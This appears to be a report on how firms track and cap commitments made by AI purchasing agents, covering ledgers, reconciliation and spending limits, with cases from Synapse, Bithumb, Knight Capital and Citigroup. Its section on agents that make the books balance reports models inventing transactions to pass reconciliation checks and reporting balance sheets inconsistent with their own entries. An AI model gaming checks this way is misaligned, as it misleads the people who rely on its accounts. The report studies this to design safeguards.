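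Telecom was the exception, with all three models doing worse on a single try. Kimi K2.5 fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. In these tasks the customer can also change the account, so the ledger may be out of date, but Uddin and colleagues attribute nearly all the telecom failures to actions the agent never took. The ledger records what the company's systems contain and doesn't list the actions the agent still has to take. Across all the tasks, such omissions made up 70.3% of the remaining failures, and wrong details another 20.4%. Many omissions occurred when the agent ran into a complication, such as a limit on payment methods, and passed the customer to a human although the policy allowed a solution.

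### From an email to a ledger entry

LedgerAgent receives its facts in fixed fields, and Zhang and colleagues' projects began with a numbered plan. Even with the numbered plan, the models sometimes misread changes to it. Qwen3.6-35B recorded the dependencies between steps almost perfectly at the start, but when the user dropped one requirement midway, it recorded the change correctly only 68% of the time.

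An email is harder to record, because someone must first decide whether its wording creates a commitment. If it does, the entry needs Singh's debtor, creditor and conditions, plus a status. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, three of four models carried out cancelled promises more often when told whom they had promised. The error fell only when they were told whether the promise was still open. Cao and colleagues' ledger records an owner and a status for each task but no creditor, which may be enough for tracking work on a proof but not for recording a debt.

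Tang and colleagues built a detector that finds promises in an agent's ordinary replies. A model reads the user's message, the agent's reply and any tool calls, and extracts each promise's exact words, the action, who will perform it, what will trigger it and any stated time. It leaves out statements of ability, such as "I can set reminders", and labels offers, such as "want me to draft it?", separately. Fixed rules then check whether the agent could keep the promise and whether it called a suitable tool.

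The researchers compared the whole system, including the model that judges replies, with 400 human labels. Agreement on the outcome of each reply was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The system tended to raise false alarms rather than miss failures, which is the safer mistake if a person reviews the flags. Using the system to check replies before they were sent, and having faulty ones rewritten, removed more empty promises than strict instructions did. The agent also declined fewer requests it could have met than it did under strict instructions.

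A firm could not use this detector unchanged for its purchasing. The detector skips emails that the agent drafts for a user, on the grounds that any promises in them belong to the user, but in purchasing those promises bind the firm. It also checks only that the agent called the right kind of tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. Finally, it looks for promises only in the agent's words, but an offer may become a debt when the supplier replies "fine".

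A firm can avoid some of this interpretation by recording each offer before sending it. The agent fills in a form with the quantity, price, delivery date and expiry date, and software saves the entry, then generates the email from it and sends it, so the entry and the offer match from the start. This works for routine orders, but negotiations often include terms the form doesn't cover, and someone still has to interpret the supplier's replies. Keeping the original message with each entry would at least let a reviewer check the interpretation.

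The software must also recognise later messages about the same entry. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The software still matched 98% of requests to the right step. But a single mistake makes a project fail, so the success rate fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with the gate. Agents with only a transcript or checklist did no worse on the reworded requests, because they interpreted the requests themselves. A system that is unsure which order an email refers to should therefore ask which one is meant.

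### Wrong and missing entries

An agent that follows its ledger closely will also follow any mistakes in it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record behind their gate. An average of about one error per project cut the success rate from 98% to 72%, and about two cut it to 41%. The worst error was marking an unfinished step as done. All 12 projects where this was the only corruption failed, usually because the agent obeyed a directive to leave the step alone. In the valve order, a false "paid" would likewise leave the supplier without its money.

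The software kept the receipts in a separate log that it could add to but not edit, and the corruption did not affect them. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from this log would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed. The other eight involved lost information about dependencies between steps, which receipts do not contain. A firm should likewise keep the evidence for each payment separate from its "paid" status.

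Researchers have paid less attention to repairing records than to building them. Ding and colleagues sorted the 435 works in their survey by what each does with an agent's stored information, and a work could count more than once. Of these, 269 covered retrieving information and 200 covered writing it, but only 87 covered checking it before use, 66 deleting it, and 27 undoing the effects of a bad record. The survey includes only a selection of works, and its counts do not measure how well any method works. It also criticizes research on task ledgers because most studies test whether an agent remembers a task, while few test whether a cancelled task stops affecting what the agent does.

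Correcting the entry may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. Ding and colleagues point to SagaLLM, a system that borrows an idea from databases and pairs each step with another that compensates for it, such as cancelling an order the agent should not have placed. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's records can cause further trouble. The restored agent may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and if the outside system treats it as new, the firm could receive 800 valves.

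A missing entry is harder to deal with than a wrong one. If the agent promised the supplier an answer by Thursday and nobody recorded it, the checklist has no line for it, the software issues no directive and the gate has nothing to refuse. An accurate-looking list may make matters worse, because the agent and its managers have less reason to search the old emails. Rebuilding the ledger from receipts will not help, because nobody has yet done anything that would produce a receipt. The firm will find the promise only by comparing the ledger with records kept outside it, such as sent mail or the supplier's files.

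## Reconciliation against outside records

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same facts and resolving the differences. Checking a bank statement against receipts is a simple example. An unexplained difference is called a break.

### From two records to a list of breaks

The firm starts by getting the outside record directly from whoever keeps it. If the purchasing agent downloads the bank statement and retypes it into a spreadsheet, the firm is partly comparing the agent's work with itself. Ordinary software can fetch the statement and save it where the agent cannot edit it. Both records must cover the same accounts and period. Software can then check that each account's opening balance, plus money in, minus money out, equals its closing balance. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its coins, skipped this check.

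Next, software matches the entries one by one. An identifier that both sides use, such as an order number, is the most reliable way to match them. Without one, the software has to rely on amounts and dates, and it may confuse two $800 payments made in the same week. Dates need some tolerance because a payment sent on Friday may not arrive until Monday. A single payment may also cover three invoices, so the software has to try combinations. Looser matching leaves less work for people but misses more errors.

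The entries left over are breaks, and most of them fall into four kinds.

| Kind of break | What the firm sees | A common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One record has an entry that should soon appear in the other | A payment is on its way |
| Missing | One record has an entry that the other lacks | The agent accepted an offer and did not record it |
| Duplicate | One record has an entry once and the other has it twice | The agent paid an invoice twice |
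| Wrong amount | The entries match except for the figure | Somebody swapped two digits |

These labels are guesses until somebody checks them. "Timing" is the most tempting label because it requires no action, and rogue traders have used similar excuses to explain away breaks. To guard against this, a firm can give every timing break a deadline. For example, it can treat a payment as missing if it hasn't reached the bank statement within three business days.

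Each break then needs a named person who must resolve it and a record of when it first appeared. A European Union regulation adopted in December 2012 sets out how firms should do this for over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts negotiated privately between two parties instead of traded on an exchange. Firms must record how long each dispute has lasted, the other party and the amount involved. They need a special process for any dispute that lasts more than five business days. Financial firms must also tell their regulator about disputes over more than €15 million that have lasted at least 15 business days. A firm that buys valves could also use age and amount to decide which breaks to escalate, though its amounts would be much smaller.

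To resolve a break, the owner checks the original evidence, such as the email that placed the order, and corrects whichever record is wrong. Adding a dated correction is better than overwriting the old entry, because a reviewer may later need to know what the ledger showed when the agent relied on it. The owner also has to deal with anything the agent did because of the error and make sure the old figure is gone from the agent's notes. If the break is too old or too large, or the other side disagrees, the owner escalates it to someone who can stop further dealings with that supplier.

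### Five orders and three records

Suppose the firm reconciles its purchases on April 30. It has the agent's ledger, a statement from each supplier and a statement from the bank.

| Order | Agent's ledger | Supplier's statement | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | $12,000, paid on the 30th | $12,000 due | No payment |
| Pump | $5,000, paid on the 3rd | $5,000 paid, plus a $5,000 credit | Two payments of $5,000 |
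| Gaskets | $1,200 due | $2,100 due | No payment |
| Brackets | No entry | $3,000 due | No payment |
| Seals | $800, paid on the 10th | $800 paid | One payment of $800 |

Only the seals match in all three records. The ledger shows payments of $17,800 and the bank shows $10,800. The $7,000 gap doesn't match the amount of any order because it is the missing $12,000 payment minus the extra $5,000 payment. If the valves had also cost $5,000, the two totals would have been equal and neither break would have shown, so the software has to match individual entries.

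The valve mismatch is probably a timing break, since the agent reported making the payment that day. If the payment isn't on the bank statement a few days later, the owner needs to ask whether the bank rejected it. The bank's and supplier's records both show two payments for the pump, so the ledger is almost certainly wrong. The firm can ask for its $5,000 back or use the credit on another order.

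The gasket figures differ by $900. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so bookkeepers who see such a difference look for swapped digits. They can't tell from the difference who swapped them, so the owner has to find the original order.

The forgotten promise was the agent's agreement, made by email, to buy the brackets. The agent never recorded it, and the bank statement could not have revealed it because no money had moved.

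Going by the ledger, the firm has only $1,200 left to pay. If the supplier is right about the gaskets, the firm actually owes $17,100, made up of $5,100 for gaskets and brackets and $12,000 for the valves, because the valve payment has not yet gone through. The $5,000 credit does not reduce this total, because only the pump supplier has to honour it.

Suppliers have good reason to list everything the firm owes them but less reason to mention overpayments. Their statements are therefore best for finding forgotten debts, while bank statements are better for finding duplicate payments.

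### How often to reconcile

If a firm reconciles every 20 working days, an error will stay in the ledger for ten days on average and 20 at most. An agent that places 50 orders a day could place up to 1,000 while relying on a wrong balance. With daily reconciliation, it could place at most 50. But each reconciliation takes work, mostly to resolve the breaks, so a firm has to decide how often to do it.

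The EU regulation ties the answer to the number of contracts that two parties have open with each other.

| Type of firm | Open contracts with one counterparty | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms and the largest other users of derivatives | 500 or more | Every business day |
| | 51 to 499 | Weekly |
| | 50 or fewer | Quarterly |
| All other companies | More than 100 | Quarterly |
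| | 100 or fewer | Yearly |

The two sides must compare the main terms of every contract and the value each puts on it. Before they make their first contract, they must also agree on how they will reconcile. A firm could sensibly ask the same of its regular suppliers. Reconciliation is in addition to confirmation, which happens once, at the start. Financial firms normally have until the end of the next business day to confirm a new contract with each other.

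The regulation counts contracts separately for each pair of firms. A bank with 400 open contracts, spread evenly over ten counterparties, has 40 with each and need only reconcile quarterly. A purchasing agent is likely to have a few contracts with each of many suppliers, so the same method would put nearly all its dealings in the lowest band. The firm would do better to count all the agent's open commitments together. The regulation's thresholds also don't depend on how quickly contracts are made and completed. Swaps often last for years, while an agent could place and complete 500 small orders in a day, so a firm should consider how fast its agent makes commitments as well as how many are open.

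### Drop copies in automated trading

Firms that trade by computer can reconcile almost continuously. An exchange reports each trade to the firm's trading software, usually over the connection the software uses to send orders. If the software loses or misreads one of these reports, its record of the firm's position is wrong from then on. Many exchanges therefore offer a drop copy, a separate report of all the firm's trades, sent as close to real time as possible.

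FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes how firms compare the drop copy with the trade notices received by their own systems. If the two differ, the firm can act at once to contain the risk, then look for the cause. Drop copies may also list changed, cancelled or rejected orders. A firm with several trading systems can combine its drop copies into one feed to monitor its total activity.

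The guide says its practices also apply to artificial intelligence, but it covers futures trading, where every message has fixed fields and the exchange's record is normally treated as correct. The nearest equivalent for a purchasing agent is a mailbox that the agent cannot edit, where the firm's mail server copies every message the agent sends or receives. The bank can also notify the firm of each payment as it happens.

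### 153,860 unconfirmed trades

Large banks once fell months behind on much simpler checks than these. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other covers the loss if a named company defaults on its bonds. Dealers arranged these contracts privately, so no exchange had a record of them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) found that the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed credit derivative trades in September 2005, more than the approximately 130,000 trades they made that month. Of the unconfirmed trades, 63% were over 30 days old and 41% were over 90 days old.

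The dealers generally entered trades promptly in their own risk systems, so each had a figure for its exposure. But they had not formally checked that the other side had recorded the same terms. They usually did this by faxing a confirmation to the other party, whose staff compared it with their own record by hand, signed it and faxed it back. This process could not keep up when the average large firm's weekly trades rose from 644 in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005.

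Hedge funds made the problem worse by transferring their side of a trade to another firm without telling the dealer. In Singh's terms, a fund that was owed money assigned the commitment, and a fund that owed money delegated it. The contracts required the dealer's consent, but dealers accepted the transfers afterwards to keep the business. A dealer typically found out when a premium arrived from a firm it had not traded with. Because premiums were quarterly, this could take 90 days or more. Until then, the dealer could have the right price and quantity on file without knowing who owed it money. Transfers made up 13% of the dealers' trades that September but 40% of the confirmations more than 30 days old.

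No dealer could stop the practice alone without losing clients to the others. In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called a meeting of all 14 dealers and their regulators. The dealers agreed to targets for reducing the backlog, confirmed more trades electronically and adopted a protocol that required consent before a transfer. By the end of October 2006 they had cut the backlog by 76%, to 37,306 trades, and the number unconfirmed for more than 30 days by 94%, to about 5,500.

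The backlog did little measurable harm. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more from an error connected with it, and both called the loss immaterial. But markets were calm, and few companies that the swaps covered had defaulted. The episode shows that firms can clear a large backlog when somebody makes them all act together, but it is little evidence of what the backlog would have cost in a crisis.

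Some of the backlog came back. Monthly trading rose from around 150,000 deals to over 400,000 in 2007, and Long Finance's *Derivative Processing Counts* reports that the backlog of older confirmations climbed to just under 30,000 by July. That was about 7% of a month's trading, still far below the 75% recorded in September 2005 for confirmations more than 30 days old. *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* reports that an industry survey counting all unprocessed trades put the average backlog at 6.6 days of business in 2007, up from 5.5 the year before.

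A firm that uses agents could run into the same problem faster, because in an afternoon it can double the number of orders they place but not the number of people who resolve the breaks.

### The gap at Synapse

Synapse was an American software company that connected financial apps to banks. When people deposited money through an app, a bank usually held it in a pooled account, and Synapse tracked how much belonged to each person. The *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, alleges that by September 2023 both Synapse and Evolve, one of its banks, knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than Synapse's ledger showed. The two companies blamed each other and never settled the matter.

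Meanwhile, Synapse was spreading customers' money across more banks. For some customers, one bank held the savings, another sent transfers out, and Evolve still handled debit cards and incoming pay. Synapse was responsible for tracking the money across all these banks to work out each person's balance.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. A buyer was willing to take over the business only if Synapse and Evolve reached an agreement and made sure the accounts at Evolve were fully funded, but they could not agree. On May 11, Synapse failed to maintain Evolve's access to its online records and stopped sending the bank its daily ledger report. Evolve and another bank, Lineage, froze the customers' accounts that day. People could not withdraw money, use their cards or receive wages, and some said they could not afford food or rent.

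A court-appointed trustee estimated the shortfall at $60–90 million. *Synapse Financial trustee seeks to end Chapter 11 case* describes a later court filing that put the shortfall at $65–95 million and the banks' holdings at about $219 million. By those figures, roughly a quarter of the customers' money was missing.

The banks had to rebuild the balances by comparing their own records with the Federal Reserve's and whatever the trustee could supply. Evolve hired a consultant to help, and Lineage hired a former Synapse employee. Evolve found "numerous material discrepancies" in one set of Synapse's ledgers and said that no bank could finish the reconciliation alone, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. NBC Los Angeles reported that the trustee had no money to pay outside investigators or even former Synapse staff. Some customers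 waited more than eight months. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that the trustee eventually wrote that the exact amounts and sources of the shortfall "have not been clearly established".

The court entered an agreed judgment in September 2025, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, so the allegations never went to trial. The CFPB will use $46 million from its penalty fund to compensate customers, but that is unlikely to repay everyone in full, according to EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout*.

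Comparing the records had alerted both companies to the break eight months before the freeze. But neither could make the other accept its figures, and Synapse kept moving money while the break was open. The break would probably have been much easier to resolve in September 2023, when Synapse still had staff and fewer transfers had gone through the newer banks. A firm should decide in advance how old or how large a break has to be before its agents stop making new commitments on the affected account.

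### Bithumb's missing bitcoins

Bithumb is South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. On the evening of February 6, 2026, it meant to pay out 620,000 won, about $400, in a promotion. Because of a staff error, it instead credited hundreds of users with a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth around $40 billion. That is nearly 3% of all the bitcoins in the world, according to The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging*.

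Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins, and all but 175 of them belonged to customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Converts Probe into On-Site Investigation over Bithumb's Erroneous Bitcoin Payout Incident*. It could credit nearly 15 times its total holdings because customers' trades changed only its internal ledger, without moving coins on the blockchain, the public record of who holds which bitcoins. The new coins were recorded in the ledger the same way as any others, and users began to sell them.

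Kim (2026), in *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times*, reports that only one person, an assistant-manager-level employee, had approved the payout. Users sold 1,788 bitcoins, and the fall in price triggered forced sales that affected about 30 people. Bithumb had made two much smaller mistaken payouts before and recovered the money. Regulators had examined the company several times since 2021 without finding the weakness. Bithumb later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

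South Korea's financial regulator then inspected the five main exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) found that three compared their ledgers with their wallets only once every 24 hours. The exchanges also had no adequate way to halt trading automatically if the comparison showed a large gap. The commission ordered them to reconcile every five minutes, set the size of gap that would trigger an automatic halt, and have accountants verify their holdings monthly instead of quarterly. A third party must also check payouts that staff enter by hand.

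All five major Korean exchanges now reconcile their balances at least every five minutes, and Bithumb does so every two, according to a Korean news report (임, 2026, *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*). The regulator was still preparing its sanctions against Bithumb in October.

Faster reconciliation would have limited the damage but not prevented the payout. Users can sell a great deal in five minutes, an interval the head of the Financial Supervisory Service called "very long". In Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb CEO Lee Jaewon Says He Sincerely Apologizes to the Public*, Bithumb's chief executive said the company monitored its total holdings in real time but had not applied the system that checks whether a payout exceeds them. Checking the payout against those holdings beforehand would have stopped it. Likewise, an agent could check the warehouse count before promising a customer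 400 valves.

### When matching records are both wrong

Suppose the agent means to order 400 valves but types 4,000. The supplier confirms 4,000, delivers 4,000 and bills for 4,000. Every record matches, and the firm has ten times as many valves as it needs. Reconciliation can show that two records agree, but both may contain the same mistake. To catch this one, the firm would have to compare the order with a record made before the agent acted, such as the workshop's original request.

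Two records can also match when both are wrong, if one is a copy of the other. If the supplier's system fills in its confirmation from the agent's order, comparing the two checks only that the order was copied correctly. At Bithumb, comparing users' balances with the internal ledger would not have revealed the error, because the balances came from that ledger. The error showed up only in a comparison with the wallets.

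A break shows that at least one record is wrong, but not which one. Synapse and Evolve were stuck at this point for months. A third record can help, as the Federal Reserve's did when the banks rebuilt their customers' balances. But if the third record has the same origin as one of the other two, agreement between them is weaker evidence, and a simple majority vote can mislead.

It is usually safer to decide beforehand which record to trust for each kind of fact. The bank's record best shows whether money left the account, a physical count best shows how many valves are in the warehouse, and the original messages best show what the two sides agreed. The firm should not accept the supplier's figure of $2,100 for the gaskets just because it comes from outside, since suppliers make mistakes too and some overcharge on purpose.

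These objections limit what a firm can conclude from a clean reconciliation, but they are weaker as arguments against doing one, because two independent records will seldom contain the same mistake by chance. Reconciliation is least likely to catch errors that both sides took from the same message.

### Agents that make the books balance

A firm might ask an agent to do the reconciling, since much of the work is reading invoices and searching old emails. But an agent told to remove every difference can do so by inventing an entry. In the example above, a false record of a $3,000 payment for brackets would remove the debt from the list even though no one had been paid.

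According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the New York company Penrose used a benchmark called AccountingBench in 2025 to test how well popular models could close the books of a real business, with a year of its finances. Closing the books means recording everything that happened in a period and checking the balances against outside statements. The strongest models began well, but as unexplained differences accumulated, some invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the balances pass the checks. Penrose sells accounting software, so it had a commercial interest in the results. One company's books are also a small sample, and the models are more than a year old.

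A later benchmark, FinBalance, points to a related fault. Models read documents from several kinds of business, wrote accounting entries and reported a balance sheet. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* says that these balance sheets differed significantly from the ones the models' own entries produced. A firm can avoid this fault by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, calculate and report the totals from the entries.

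Invented entries are harder to prevent, but a firm can make them less useful. It can refuse any entry that does not point to an outside document, such as a bank line or a supplier's message, and have software check that the document exists and that no other entry has used it. It can also let the agent report "$3,000 unexplained" and still complete its task, which gives the agent less reason to make something up. Accountants put differences they can't explain into a suspense account, where anyone can see that they are unresolved. Each item in that account needs an owner and a record of how long it has been open, like any other break, or the account will become a place to hide breaks.

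Even with these precautions, the agent that made the commitments should not make the final decision on whether they match the outside records. It can suggest that a supplier's entry for $3,000 refers to an email of the 9th, and a person or separate software can accept or reject the match.

### Asking the other side

Many promises have no outside statement to check against. An agent may have told a customer that an engineer will call on Friday, or told a supplier that the firm will probably order again in June. The other party's messages are then the best outside record. A firm can search the mailbox copies for phrases such as "as you promised" or "we're still waiting", which often point to a commitment that the agent never recorded.

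Other systems produce useful records as part of their normal operation. A calendar shows which meetings outsiders have accepted, a courier's tracking shows which parcels arrived, and a file-sharing service lists who can still open a folder. That list is the natural place to check whether the agent has withdrawn a contractor's access, because it shows what the contractor can still open.

The most direct way to check a record is to ask the counterparty. During the credit derivatives backlog, some dealers contacted their counterparties informally to check the main terms of a trade before the formal confirmation went out. Of the nine dealers GAO reviewed, five generally did this, two did it only for riskier trades, and two generally did not because their counterparties preferred not to. A firm with hundreds of small suppliers would probably meet the same reluctance, so it could ask the largest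 ones every month and a random sample of the rest.

The wording of a request to a supplier affects what the firm learns. A busy supplier may say yes to "Please confirm that we owe you $1,200" without looking. "What do you think we owe you, and what have we promised you?" takes more effort to answer but can reveal an order the firm doesn't know about. Silence proves little in either case. The firm should also state that the request is a check of its records and not an order, or a supplier might take a question about an expired offer as a sign that the firm still wants the goods.

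Someone other than the agent should send these requests and receive the answers, for the same reason that software should fetch the bank statement. Choosing whom to ask matters even more. If the firm writes only to the suppliers in the agent's ledger, it will never hear from the one making the brackets. It should instead take its list of names from the mail server, which has the address of everyone the agent has written to.

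## Limits on what agents may commit, and stopping them with obligations open

Reconciliation usually finds a bad commitment after the agent has made it. If the agent orders 4,000 valves at $30 each when the workshop asked for 400, the firm may owe $120,000 before anyone compares the records. A limit caps what an agent may do, and software that checks each order against the limit before sending it can prevent the debt. But a bad order can fall within the limit, and a firm that stops its agent still owes whatever the agent has already promised.

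### Four kinds of limit

| Limit on | Example for a purchasing agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | No order over $15,000 | Ten orders of $14,000 |
| Rate | No more than five orders an hour | A slow build-up over several weeks |
| Total exposure | Payments, orders and open offers stay under $60,000 | Bad purchases within the budget |
| Cumulative loss | The agent stops after $2,000 of late fees and duplicate payments | Losses that nobody has recorded yet |

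Loss limits work better for traders than for purchasing agents. A bank can revalue its shares every second at the market price, but a firm may not learn for weeks that its agent has paid too much for valves.

A limit on an order's total value also misses some typing errors. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so only a check on the price would catch the error. Likewise, 400 valves at $30 and 30 valves at $400 both cost $12,000.

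When an order exceeds a limit, trading software can respond with a soft block, which is a warning the trader can override. It can also apply a hard block, which stops the order unless someone with authority changes the limit or approves an exception. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions is weaker than either, because it triggers no warning or block if the agent forgets or misreads it. If the software warns only the agent, the agent decides whether its own order should go ahead.

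### What the trading rules require

In the United States, the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. The controls must also be designed to reject orders of the wrong size or price and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

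When the SEC proposed the rule, one commenter wanted brokers to count only executed orders towards the total. The SEC refused because a computer can send many orders before the first results come back. Brokers must count orders as they enter them. They may count orders that are unlikely to execute at less than full value, provided they keep checking the accuracy of their estimates. A firm could treat its agents' offers the same way, though many suppliers may accept at once if the market price drops.

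The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the limits. Before the rule, some brokers let customers run the checks on their own trading, which the SEC compared to customers policing themselves. An agent that can edit the file containing its spending limit is in the same position as those customers.

The European Union's standard is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk department has verified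 the order and a designated person has authorised it.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on how national supervisors should apply these rules (ESMA, 2026). The briefing, which the Dutch regulator AFM has posted in full online, clarifies RTS 6 without amending it. ESMA says that hard blocks are compulsory and soft blocks "strongly recommended". A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, and traders may not get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

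The briefing also discusses artificial intelligence, which RTS 6 does not mention. It warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour. A firm could have this problem if it kept adjusting its purchasing agent's instructions without rechecking the limits.

### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its software made stock trades that nobody wanted. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

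Knight's order router took in large "parent" orders and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. An old feature, called Power Peg, had a function that counted the shares bought and stopped the child orders when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

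In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to replace Power Peg. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on August 1 with that setting switched on, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. With no working count, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Another part of Knight's system had a record that the parent orders were full but did not pass this information to the router.

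The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. On balance, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of these stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would have been little help. Knight had other limits, but none of them could stop the router:

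- The unexplained shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not block any orders.
- Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that had not yet executed. Knight had no limit for the whole firm that would automatically block orders.
- The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart.
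- A cap on prices did not apply to these orders, because customers had sent them before the market opened.

Senior staff saw the positions building up soon after the market opened, but the account also held shares from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

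Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the problem almost at once. The purchasing equivalent is to compare the number of valves the agent has ordered with the number the workshop requested, and to block further orders if the agent has ordered more than requested. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

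### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business did have hard blocks, and they stopped more than half of a huge mistaken order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), two British regulators, investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fuller account of the day.

On May 2, 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, for a total of $444 billion.

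The trader checked one figure, which should have shown the basket's true value. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. A last window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

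| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading was set to be spread over the whole day. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken order and 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total.

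The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each share separately. One stopped any single order above $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could in theory reach $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of $87 billion. There was no hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident.

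London did have a soft limit of $100 million on the total. It triggered a message, but because the data feed was missing, the message showed only that the software could not find the basket's value. One failure therefore disabled two checks that looked independent. If a firm's software can't calculate an agent's total exposure, it should block new commitments until it can.

Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

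The staff monitoring the trades did not stop them either. The team that normally did this was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, that desk called colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team did not email the covering desk until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

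### Three agents and the last $10,000

Citigroup checked each share separately and so missed the total. Agents working in parallel can also miss their total spending, even if each one checks the balance, because the balance may change between the check and the purchase.

Suppose the firm has used $50,000 of a $60,000 budget. Three agents look up the balance at about the same time, and each sees $10,000 free. Each then commits $8,000, and the total reaches $74,000.

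The remedy is to make checking the balance and claiming the money a single step. Ordinary software, here called the budget service, keeps the total and handles one request at a time:

1. Before making an offer, the agent asks the budget service to reserve the full amount and gives the request a unique number.
2. The service adds together what the firm has already committed, what it has reserved for other offers and the new amount. If the sum is within the limit, the service records the reservation. Otherwise, it refuses.
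3. The agent may send the offer only after the service has recorded the reservation.
4. If the supplier accepts, the service turns the reservation into a commitment for the agreed price and frees any difference.
5. If the supplier declines or the offer expires, the service releases the money.

The service accepts a new request only if C + R + x ≤ L, where C is the amount committed, R the amount reserved, x the amount requested and L the limit. The table shows how this procedure applies to the three agents.

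| Event | Committed | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The first agent reserves $8,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| The service refuses the other two agents | $50,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| The first agent's supplier accepts at $7,500 | $57,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

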